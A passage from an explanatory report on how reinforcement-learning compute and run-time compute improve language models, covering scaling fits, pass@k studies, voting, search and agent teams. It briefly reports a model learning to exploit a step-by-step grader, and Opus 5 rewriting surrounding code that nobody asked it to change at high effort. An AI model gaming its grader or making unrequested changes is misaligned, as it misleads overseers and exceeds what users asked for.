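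The formula separates a recipe's ceiling from how quickly the recipe approaches it, which a short experiment can easily confuse. The table compares two imaginary recipes that both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at 30,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe, lower ceiling | Slow recipe, higher ceiling |
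|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 69% |

A team that stopped at 10,000 hours would pick the wrong recipe. In real training runs, Khatri's team found that increasing the rollout limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

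Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision gave one of the biggest gains, raising the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. It helps because the chips that generate rollouts run different software from the chips that train the model on them, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. Three other changes also raised the ceiling: changing the formula that limits each update, ignoring groups in which every rollout scored the same, and permanently dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of its attempts.

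Other choices mainly changed how quickly the run reached its ceiling. These included how to average over tokens and problems, whether to divide by the standard deviation, and how to penalise long answers. Letting the two sets of chips work without waiting for each other got the run to about the same ceiling sooner. With the total batch fixed, giving each problem 8 rollouts or 32 made hardly any difference.

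The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than this suggests. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most variants reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The ceilings of three identical runs also varied by about 2 points either way. So a weakness in one part of a recipe can matter a lot or very little, depending on the other parts.

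A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But that is only a doubling of compute, and each curve applies to a single starting model and data set. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, considers such fits very far from the power laws of pre-training. A team can use the fits to decide which run to continue, but not to predict how well a model ten times larger would do.

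### Larger runs in 2026

In later work, Shen and colleagues trained small models to solve chess puzzles. They point out that the ceiling, A, can't be identified reliably until a run has nearly levelled off, and that most runs stop well before then. They instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. The line was steeper for models trained on more pre-training text, so the same tenfold increase in RL compute produced a larger improvement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both the S-curve and the straight line from a simplified model of how RL shifts a model's choice of strategy. In their tests, how well either shape predicted later training depended on the subject and the mix of training problems.

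Companies also report straight-line gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose too. The pass@16 result is relevant to whether RL adds new abilities, which the next section discusses. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, kept improving over several thousand updates, although its base model was not trained on any reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks.

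These charts are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because both companies counted updates instead of FLOP. Microsoft's team raised the maximum length of a rollout from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during training, so a late update could take far more compute than an early one. The team also switched to newer base models partway through and carried the earlier progress over by fine-tuning, so some of the improvement came from better pre-training. The results show that long RL runs can remain stable and keep improving the model, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much ten times the compute would improve it.

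*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether small training runs can predict the results of runs with far more compute, in this case up to a hundred times as much. The team trained small networks from scratch at Google DeepMind to play two video games. Average game scores rose too unevenly to predict, so the team compared every pair of trained players on the same levels and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. Ten times the compute added about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough to win roughly four comparisons out of five. The team argues against expecting such laws in every environment, because in one of the games the best model size fell over part of the compute range before rising again.

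### How little a rollout teaches

There is a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from RL. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas a rollout of thousands of tokens may end in a single score. Dubois calls this a major hurdle for agents, since nobody knows until the end of a very long task whether the model was on the right track, or which of its actions made the difference. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, put the argument into a formula:

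bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

The first factor is easy to estimate. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 80,000N FLOP by the 8N rule and yields one score. For the same compute, pre-training covers about 13,000 tokens and yields a correction at each one.

The second factor depends on the pass rate p, the chance that the model already gives the right answer. Seeing the right answer conveys −log₂ p bits, so it teaches most when the model was least expecting it. Learning only whether an attempt was right conveys, on average,

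−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is never more than one.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, seeing the correct answer gives a model nearly 900 times as much information as a score on its own attempt. At 99%, the score provides more information, because a rare failure is informative. Patel argues that the range of pass rates where RL works well is narrower than it looks. A model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens starts with a pass rate of 0.001%, and if each tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of compute, it would spend most of its training at pass rates where scores provide almost no information. This is why RL comes after pre-training. R1-Zero could learn from its own attempts because it already solved 15.6% of AIME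 problems when RL began.

Even at the ideal pass rate of 50%, a 13,000-token rollout provides only one bit of information, while the same amount of text carries about 37,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss. This comparison is unfair to RL because most of those 37,000 bits are noise that no model could predict. Counting only the loss above the irreducible floor leaves 3,000 to 5,000 bits, depending on the constants used. The gap widens with longer rollouts.

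### Ord's comparison of slopes

Toby Ord found a similar pattern in OpenAI's two charts of o1's test scores, one for RL compute and one for run-time compute. Each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. By Ord's reading, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with the increase in run-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with the increase in RL compute. The RL line is therefore about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

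A later chart for o3, o1's successor, showed a similar trend, with RL compute growing about 10,000-fold as the score rose from 26% to 88%. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing RL compute tenfold improves performance about as much as tripling run-time compute. This low return hardly mattered at first, because RL used so little compute. Raising RL from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds only 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

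The comparison relies on charts that have no numbers on their compute axes and come from one company and mostly one kind of exam. The effects of RL and run-time compute are also hard to separate. RL teaches a model to use longer reasoning, so some of the gain on the RL chart may come from longer answers, and without RL, scores would probably have risen much less with run-time compute. Ord's figures describe fairly well how o1 and o3 improved on AIME, but they are weaker evidence about RL on other kinds of task, where a developer may be starting from a low score and a short training run.

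### Denser rewards, better problems and more useful bits

One reply to the information argument is to give each rollout more than one score. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the options. Scoring only the final outcome takes little compute but gives a weak signal. Rules that reward partial progress give more frequent feedback, and a second model can grade each step of the reasoning, which takes extra inference compute. Step-by-step grading would directly address the problem of blunders in successful rollouts, but the grader must recognise a good step before anyone knows how the attempt will end. DeepSeek tried it for R1 and had difficulty, partly because the model could learn to exploit the grader.

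Choosing better problems has worked more reliably. A developer who keeps pass rates between 10% and 80%, as Microsoft's team did, gets between 0.47 and 1 bit from each score instead of almost nothing. *CoScale-RL* (2026) adds worked solutions for problems that the model can't solve, fine-tunes the model on them, and moves each problem to RL once the model solves it often enough. Better problem selection improves the second factor in Patel's formula, but a right-or-wrong score still can't convey more than one bit.

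Developers can also fine-tune other models on the correct rollouts that RL finds, which gives those models a correction at every token. DeepSeek found that small models learned more from R1's solutions than from going through the same RL themselves. Developers can therefore run the compute-intensive search once and use its results to train many models.

The strongest reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from web text has little to do with completing a task, and finished texts rarely show how their writers noticed and corrected mistakes. A score on a real task is directly relevant to what the developer wants. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 updates of 8,192 rollouts each. If each score was simply right or wrong, the scores conveyed at most 1.6 million bits in total, or about 200 kilobytes. The training still raised mathematics scores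 for both models they tested. So few bits could hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch, but they can change which of its existing methods it uses.

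## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 15.6% to 71%. The base model may already have been able to solve the extra problems but rarely did so, in which case RL only brought out an existing ability (elicitation). Or RL may have taught the model something new. A single score can't show which happened, so researchers ask more narrowly whether the model after RL solves problems that the earlier model would not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

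### Testing with hundreds of attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, with a large k such as 128, 256 or 1,024. Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time and RL raises that to 60%. Pass@1 rises by 58 points, but pass@256 hardly changes because it was already 99.4%. If RL had instead taught the model to solve a problem the base model could never solve, pass@256 would have risen from zero. The RL-trained model should therefore keep its lead over the base model as k grows only if it has gained new abilities, rather than just become more reliable.

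Models can sometimes pass this test by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The test also has no natural value for k, the number of attempts. With enough attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct proof, so a researcher who picks a very large k counts tiny probabilities as abilities.

Token limits can also make RL seem to create new abilities. A base model that rambles until it runs out of tokens fails the problem, and if RL teaches it to finish in time, its score rises even though it has learned no new mathematics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at the problem and got every one wrong. By that standard, RL rarely extended what a model could solve. But a model that solves a problem 10% of the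 time will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so even some of the gains that pass this test may come from abilities the base model already had.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that RL brings out existing abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics problems. Each pair received the same prompts and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The RL versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base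 model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The team found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams.

In the team's own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could.

The base model can reach correct answers to hard problems through sound reasoning, not just lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model had solved 25 of these at least once, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Pass@k can also detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger model.

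*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small but clear example of RL bringing out existing abilities. RL enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model had also solved each of the 29 at least once when sampled 64 times per problem.

But the base models could already solve most of these problems, so they had little need to learn anything new during RL. The RL runs were also modest by current standards. Yue's team limited its conclusion to "current" methods and left open whether models trained with RL for much longer would overtake their base models.

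### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task in which they controlled what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order of words, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, until it knew what each function did from its name alone. Then they used RL to train it to apply two functions in a row, as in func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

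RL on only single functions gave about 90% accuracy on those, but less than 25% on chains of two and almost zero on longer chains. Including chains of two in RL raised accuracy from 5% to around 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kind of chains of two never raised accuracy above 2.6% on chains of three, so examples of composition weren't enough.

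On chains of five functions, the RL model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1,024. But on single functions and pairs, the lead shrank as k grew, as Yue's team had found. Yuan and colleagues conclude that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill, an effect they call the "reranking illusion". The skill also transferred to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A model that had already learned the puzzle's basics solved 35% of three-number problems after RL on strings, compared with 17% before.

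Whether this counts as creating an ability depends partly on the definition, since the model already knew every function and learned only to chain them. RL also doesn't always teach chaining. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. Yuan's team attributes this to the lack of combined problems in the training. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. In its experiments on a form of modular arithmetic, RL extended two-step chains to three to five steps if the fine-tuning data already contained some chains, but brought no improvement if it didn't. Llama had presumably seen nested function calls in ordinary code, so it may have had the beginnings of the skill before Yuan's experiment.

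Some evidence also comes from ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Using these pairs for RL instead of separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Models without this training already solved many of the chains, so the result shows that the skill extends to longer problems but not that it was new.

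### Starting from zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used problems that the starting model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the pre-training text could not have contained any solutions. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family and solved none of them.

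Ordinary RL failed because every attempt scored zero. The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Progress soon stalled with complete solutions still extremely rare, but those few were enough to make the original pass-or-fail reward useful. After the team switched back to it, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The final model solved essentially every test puzzle in the family.

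By the pass@k standard this is a new ability, and a researcher who had stopped the run after 400 updates would have missed it. But in a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they required similar reasoning. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to success, while practice on equally difficult number puzzles did not.

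Long RL runs can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, where prolonged training helped most on tasks the base model did badly on, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked RL training on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers interpret this as a short phase of discovery followed by a long phase of growing reliability.

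A model can learn to solve new problems during RL even when its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with no successes in 256 attempts became solvable during RL, while others stopped being solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger effect from RL on problems selected because the model could nearly solve them. The trained models solved 226 (42%) of the 538 problems that the base models had failed 256 times.

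Some of those 226 could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. For luck to explain the whole 42%, the base models would have needed a typical success rate of about 0.2% on these problems. That is possible for some of them but unlikely for most, so the training probably did extend the range of problems the models could solve.

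The effect of RL also depends on the type of task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL on tool use did not improve plain mathematical reasoning, but slightly improved performance on questions where the model had to use the result of one search to decide what to search for next. Fine-tuning on matched data made the model slightly worse at these questions.

### The chess experiment

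Most of these studies used models whose pre-training text is too large to search for similar problems, and they could only estimate small probabilities by sampling. Shen and colleagues avoided both difficulties by using chess, where they knew every game in the training data and could calculate a model's probability for each legal move.

They pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The models never saw English, since their vocabulary was 81 tokens for things such as pieces and squares. For fine-tuning, the team used a pre-trained model to generate several continuations from a puzzle's starting position, joined them into a "reasoning trace", and added the best one as the answer. They then ran RL on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.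 They removed from the pre-training data any game containing a position from the puzzle sets.

They first tested the simplest version of the elicitation view, in which RL sharpens all of a model's preferences by the same amount:

probability after RL ∝ (probability before RL)^α, with α > 1

Suppose a model gives one wrong move a probability of 60%, another wrong move 30% and the correct move 10%. With α = 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. Uniform sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it makes a correct move rarer if a wrong one is already more likely. In a model with 50 million parameters, the best single value of α after 750 RL updates was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model's choices before and after RL. RL had also changed which moves the model was most likely to choose.

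The changes depended on how hard the puzzle was:

- On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three.
- On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. In one example, the pre-trained model gave about 95% to a wrong move and almost nothing to the right one, which became the model's first choice during RL.
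- On harder puzzles, RL also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, leaving the correct one outside the top three.

A model can still find a move whose probability is just below 5%. At 4%, it will find the move at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so Yue's team could reasonably call an increase in that probability elicitation. But most puzzles require several correct moves. If a solution takes three moves and the model has an independent 4% chance of finding each, it succeeds about once in 16,000 attempts. If RL raises each chance to 50%, it succeeds about once in eight. Before RL, the model could find each step but was unlikely to find the whole solution in any practical number of attempts. This helps reconcile Yue's results with Yuan's, because RL can produce a new solution by bringing out steps the model could already find.

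For complete puzzles, pass@1 rose substantially in every model size the team studied in detail. Pass@16 improved in the smallest, with 20 million parameters, but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. In those larger models, spending the same compute on more pre-training could raise pass@16 further than RL did. Shen's team attributes the flat curves to losses on puzzles where RL strengthened wrong moves, which offset gains on puzzles where the models newly favoured correct ones. The pass@16 averages also leave out the hardest group of puzzles, which the models rarely solved, so they miss some of the positions where RL most often made rare correct moves more likely.

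RL made the models consider a wider range of moves and choose better among them, but it did not make them look further ahead. They still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. Some things are also easier in chess than in language, because each puzzle has one designated solution that a program can check exactly. The detailed measurements of move probabilities come from one small model, so the proportions may not carry over to large language models. Still, the experiment shows that RL can do more than sharpen existing preferences, even when pass@16 barely changes.

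### What sets the ceiling

If RL only brings out existing abilities, pre-training limits which problems a model can solve, and more RL compute can at best make the model's occasional successes reliable. That would still be valuable, since Yue's team found that after training with each of six RL algorithms, pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If RL can also discover solutions, it can raise the limit set by pre-training, and a developer has a reason to keep training after the easy gains in reliability are gone.

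The evidence suggests that short RL runs on familiar problems mostly bring out abilities the model already has. RL can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if it already has the component skills and the training gives it a way to build on them, such as problems that combine those skills, partial credit, or easier tasks that lead up to harder ones. Pre-training therefore limits what a model can feasibly learn through RL, but it doesn't fix the set of problems the model can ever solve.

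The starting success rate therefore matters when deciding where to spend compute. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that because RL depends on some early successes, developers need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field they want a model to master. The Manufactoria result shows that demonstrations aren't always necessary. A program could grade those puzzles one test at a time, so the model could get its first successes through partial credit. But for a task with no such checks and no early successes, a developer would have to improve the pre-training or pay for demonstrations before more RL compute could help.

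## What does more run-time compute improve?

More run-time compute lets a trained model calculate in steps, try alternatives and correct mistakes, but it doesn't add to the knowledge the model has stored. It therefore helps most on tasks that break into steps, and on those where a right answer is easier to recognise than to find.

Companies now let customers choose how much run-time compute a model uses. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, each with a choice of effort levels. The researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that the choice of model reflects size and training budget, while the effort level reflects run-time compute. Developers can use that compute in several ways, each with its own limits.

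### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more run-time compute is to let the model write more before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, in a fixed number of layers, which may not be enough for a hard calculation. Writing down intermediate results lets it use them when it produces later tokens. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves only an addition. Longer reasoning also lets the model check results and backtrack, and RL strengthens this behavior.

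Mistakes limit the gains from longer reasoning. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, a chain of 100 steps avoids such errors only 37% of the time. Dubois describes the same problem in agents, which have some chance of going wrong every couple of minutes. More reasoning helps only as long as the model corrects old errors faster than it makes new ones.

The steps also have to run one after another, so the user has to wait. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says that GPT-5.5 Pro is basically GPT-5.5 with more run-time compute, and that doubling the compute may bring only a small gain. Dubois rarely finds the wait worthwhile, but knows many mathematicians who leave Pro running for an hour or two.

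### Many attempts at the same problem

A developer can instead run the model many times on one problem. The attempts are independent, so they can run at the same time on different chips. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts often adds about the same number of percentage points to pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time.

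| Attempts | Solved, easier half | Solved, harder half | Solved, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 28 points, though the scores on the easier and harder halves of the test don't each rise in a straight line. A problem with success rate p stays mostly unsolved until the number of attempts nears 1/p, and then the model soon solves it. The model therefore gains most of the easier problems with the first increase and most of the harder ones with the last. Real tests contain problems of many difficulties, and if their success rates are spread evenly over the powers of ten, each tenfold increase lets the model solve about the same number of new problems. The overall score then rises in a straight line until the problems run out.

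*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made this pattern well known. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts.

Extra attempts soon stop helping if the remaining problems are ones the model almost never solves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same 55.9% chance, four attempts would have solved 96%. Sol must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so within four attempts it solved most of the tasks it had failed on the first.

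### Finding the right attempt

Making many attempts is of little use without a way to tell which answers are right. The 82% in the table assumes a perfect checker. A less reliable checker might accept every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the developer uses the first answer it accepts, that answer is right 92% of the time on the easier problems, where the model produces about 11 right answers for every accepted wrong one. On the harder problems, the model produces ten accepted wrong answers for every right one, so the chosen answer is right only 9% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the developer would get about 50% of the test right, and further attempts wouldn't improve that.

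A checker that seems very accurate can still fail on the problems that need many attempts. Checking is most reliable for formal proofs, because a program can check every step. Software tests are good but incomplete, since code can pass them and still be wrong. When no program can check the answer, another model or a person has to, and mistakes are much more common.

Voting needs no checker because the developer takes the most common answer. This method improved R1-Zero's AIME score. The right answer can win with only 10% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are when the answer is a number.

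Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be selected, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If those percentages are reversed, the votes are right only 25% and 2% of the time. On a test split equally between these two kinds of problem, the average score would stay at 50% however many attempts were included in each vote. Brown's team found that accuracy with voting or selection by a reward model levelled off after several hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising.

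Choosing among attempts still helps in practice. In November 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its two-hour test for engineering job applicants. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, the model tied with the best human candidate when working normally, but beat every candidate when it explored several solutions in parallel and picked the best.

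### Search over partial answers

Restarting a failed attempt from the beginning discards its good steps. A search method instead has the model propose several next steps, scores the resulting partial answers, and continues only from the most promising ones.

Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of steps a model has to write. If a problem needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so the model would write about 10,000 steps on average to find a solution. With a perfect check after every step, it would need two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all.

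It is rarely possible to check whether a single reasoning step helps solve the problem, because a step can be correct and lead nowhere, or look odd and turn out to be key. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues used a second model to score the steps of mathematics solutions and guide a search. Search helped on moderately difficult problems. On easy ones, heavy search could lower accuracy because it found steps that the second model scored too highly, and no method helped much on the hardest. Developers have since relied more on training models to explore and backtrack within one long chain of reasoning, which avoids the separate scorer but depends on the model's ability to judge its own progress.

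### Teams of agents

For large tasks, one agent can divide the work among other agents and combine their results. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting uses four agents by default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand.

Teams of agents save time if the task divides well. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can't finish more than five times faster than one agent. Agents may also repeat each other's work or make choices that don't fit together, and the lead agent has to read what they produce. On a task that doesn't divide, a team just makes several attempts at the same thing, which need a checker like any others.

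In OpenAI's tests, four agents did somewhat better than one. The score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests searching for obscure information online, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. The gain on Terminal-Bench removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures. OpenAI also says that teams reached better results sooner. However, its charts of score against time count only the lead agent's time, while its cost figures include every agent's tokens, so a team can look very efficient in terms of time but expensive in terms of cost.

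### Which tasks gain

Mathematics, code and puzzles gain the most from more run-time compute. Their problems can be broken into steps, and a model can often test a candidate answer by substituting it back, running the program or comparing it with the examples. In mathematics, o1's AIME score rose steeply with run-time compute. In code, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high on Vibe Code Bench, a set of programming tasks, according to results from the testing company Vals.ai reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

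Agents also do better on some security tasks when they have more time. In ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and on 33.7% with a six-hour limit. The agent can reliably check each attempted attack by running it.

The best-known example for puzzles is ARC-AGI-1, where a model has to infer a rule from a few examples of transformed coloured grids. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 80% in December 2024 using a very large amount of run-time compute. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, no other model had matched that score by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 per puzzle.

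More run-time compute does little for factual recall, because the model has to have stored the facts during training. Extra reasoning can only rule out impossible answers or help the model retrieve a fact through a related one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that, among models with public parameters, accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, closely follows model size. This is indirect evidence, because the comparison doesn't vary the amount of reasoning. Capable reasoning also doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing. Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

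A model with a search engine can use run-time compute to look up facts by finding and comparing pages, so its parameters matter less. BrowseComp scores above 90% show that this can work well.

Models do worse on some tasks with more effort. Opus 5's score on Vibe Code Bench fell from 89.8% at high effort to 88.3% and 88.4% at the two levels above it, which also cost far more. Vals.ai found that the top levels tended to produce more complex programs with more errors. The drop of about 1.5 points could be partly noise, but Opus 5 also did slightly worse at maximum effort on two other coding benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports Cheng-Yuan Lee's explanation that more reasoning gave the model more opportunity to do things nobody had asked for. Lee is a developer of FrontierCode, a coding test that penalises unnecessary changes. For one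 small repair, Opus 5 changed a single character at its lowest effort setting but rewrote the surrounding code at its second-highest.

Open-ended research lies somewhere in between. The research organisation METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already competed for almost two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human work costs roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement, so $10,000 would have bought about 4%. Even the best agent was better value than people only on budgets up to $3,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but METR checked more carefully and found only random variation. When each test is noisy, trying more ideas also produces more false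 successes. Newer models may do better.

### What current models gain from more effort

Published scores for 2026 models mostly show clear but diminishing gains from more run-time compute. The table compares each model's scores at different amounts of compute.

| Model | Test | Less compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Vibe Code Bench | 76.7% (low effort) | 89.8% (high) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62 (high effort) | 65 (max) |
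| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents' Last Exam | 51.9 (medium effort) | 53.6 (best result) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% (one agent) | 91.9% (four agents) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym | 24.9% (two hours) | 33.7% (six hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 88.0% (one attempt) | 99.2% (within four) |

The Fable 5.2 figures come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi. The Intelligence Index combines several tests, and Agents' Last Exam covers long professional tasks in 55 fields. The rows aren't directly comparable, because each company defines its own effort levels, which don't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, and because "within four" assumes a perfect checker.

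Claude Opus 4.5's results give a rough estimate of how much performance improves with more output tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the older Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points with 48% fewer tokens. Going from medium to high effort therefore slightly more than doubled the tokens and added 4.3 points.

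Headline scores usually don't show how performance changes with effort level. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the best score from any effort level, so readers can't see what a typical setting achieves or whether the highest setting did worse than the one below it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 is more informative because it shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

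Differences in effort can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at maximum effort, and that Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The last step up in effort often raises cost much more than performance, so Fable might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for considerably less money.

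### The compute behind mathematical results

The best-documented large use of run-time compute in mathematics is a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Anthropic had a team of agents write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, in a little under two weeks. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens.

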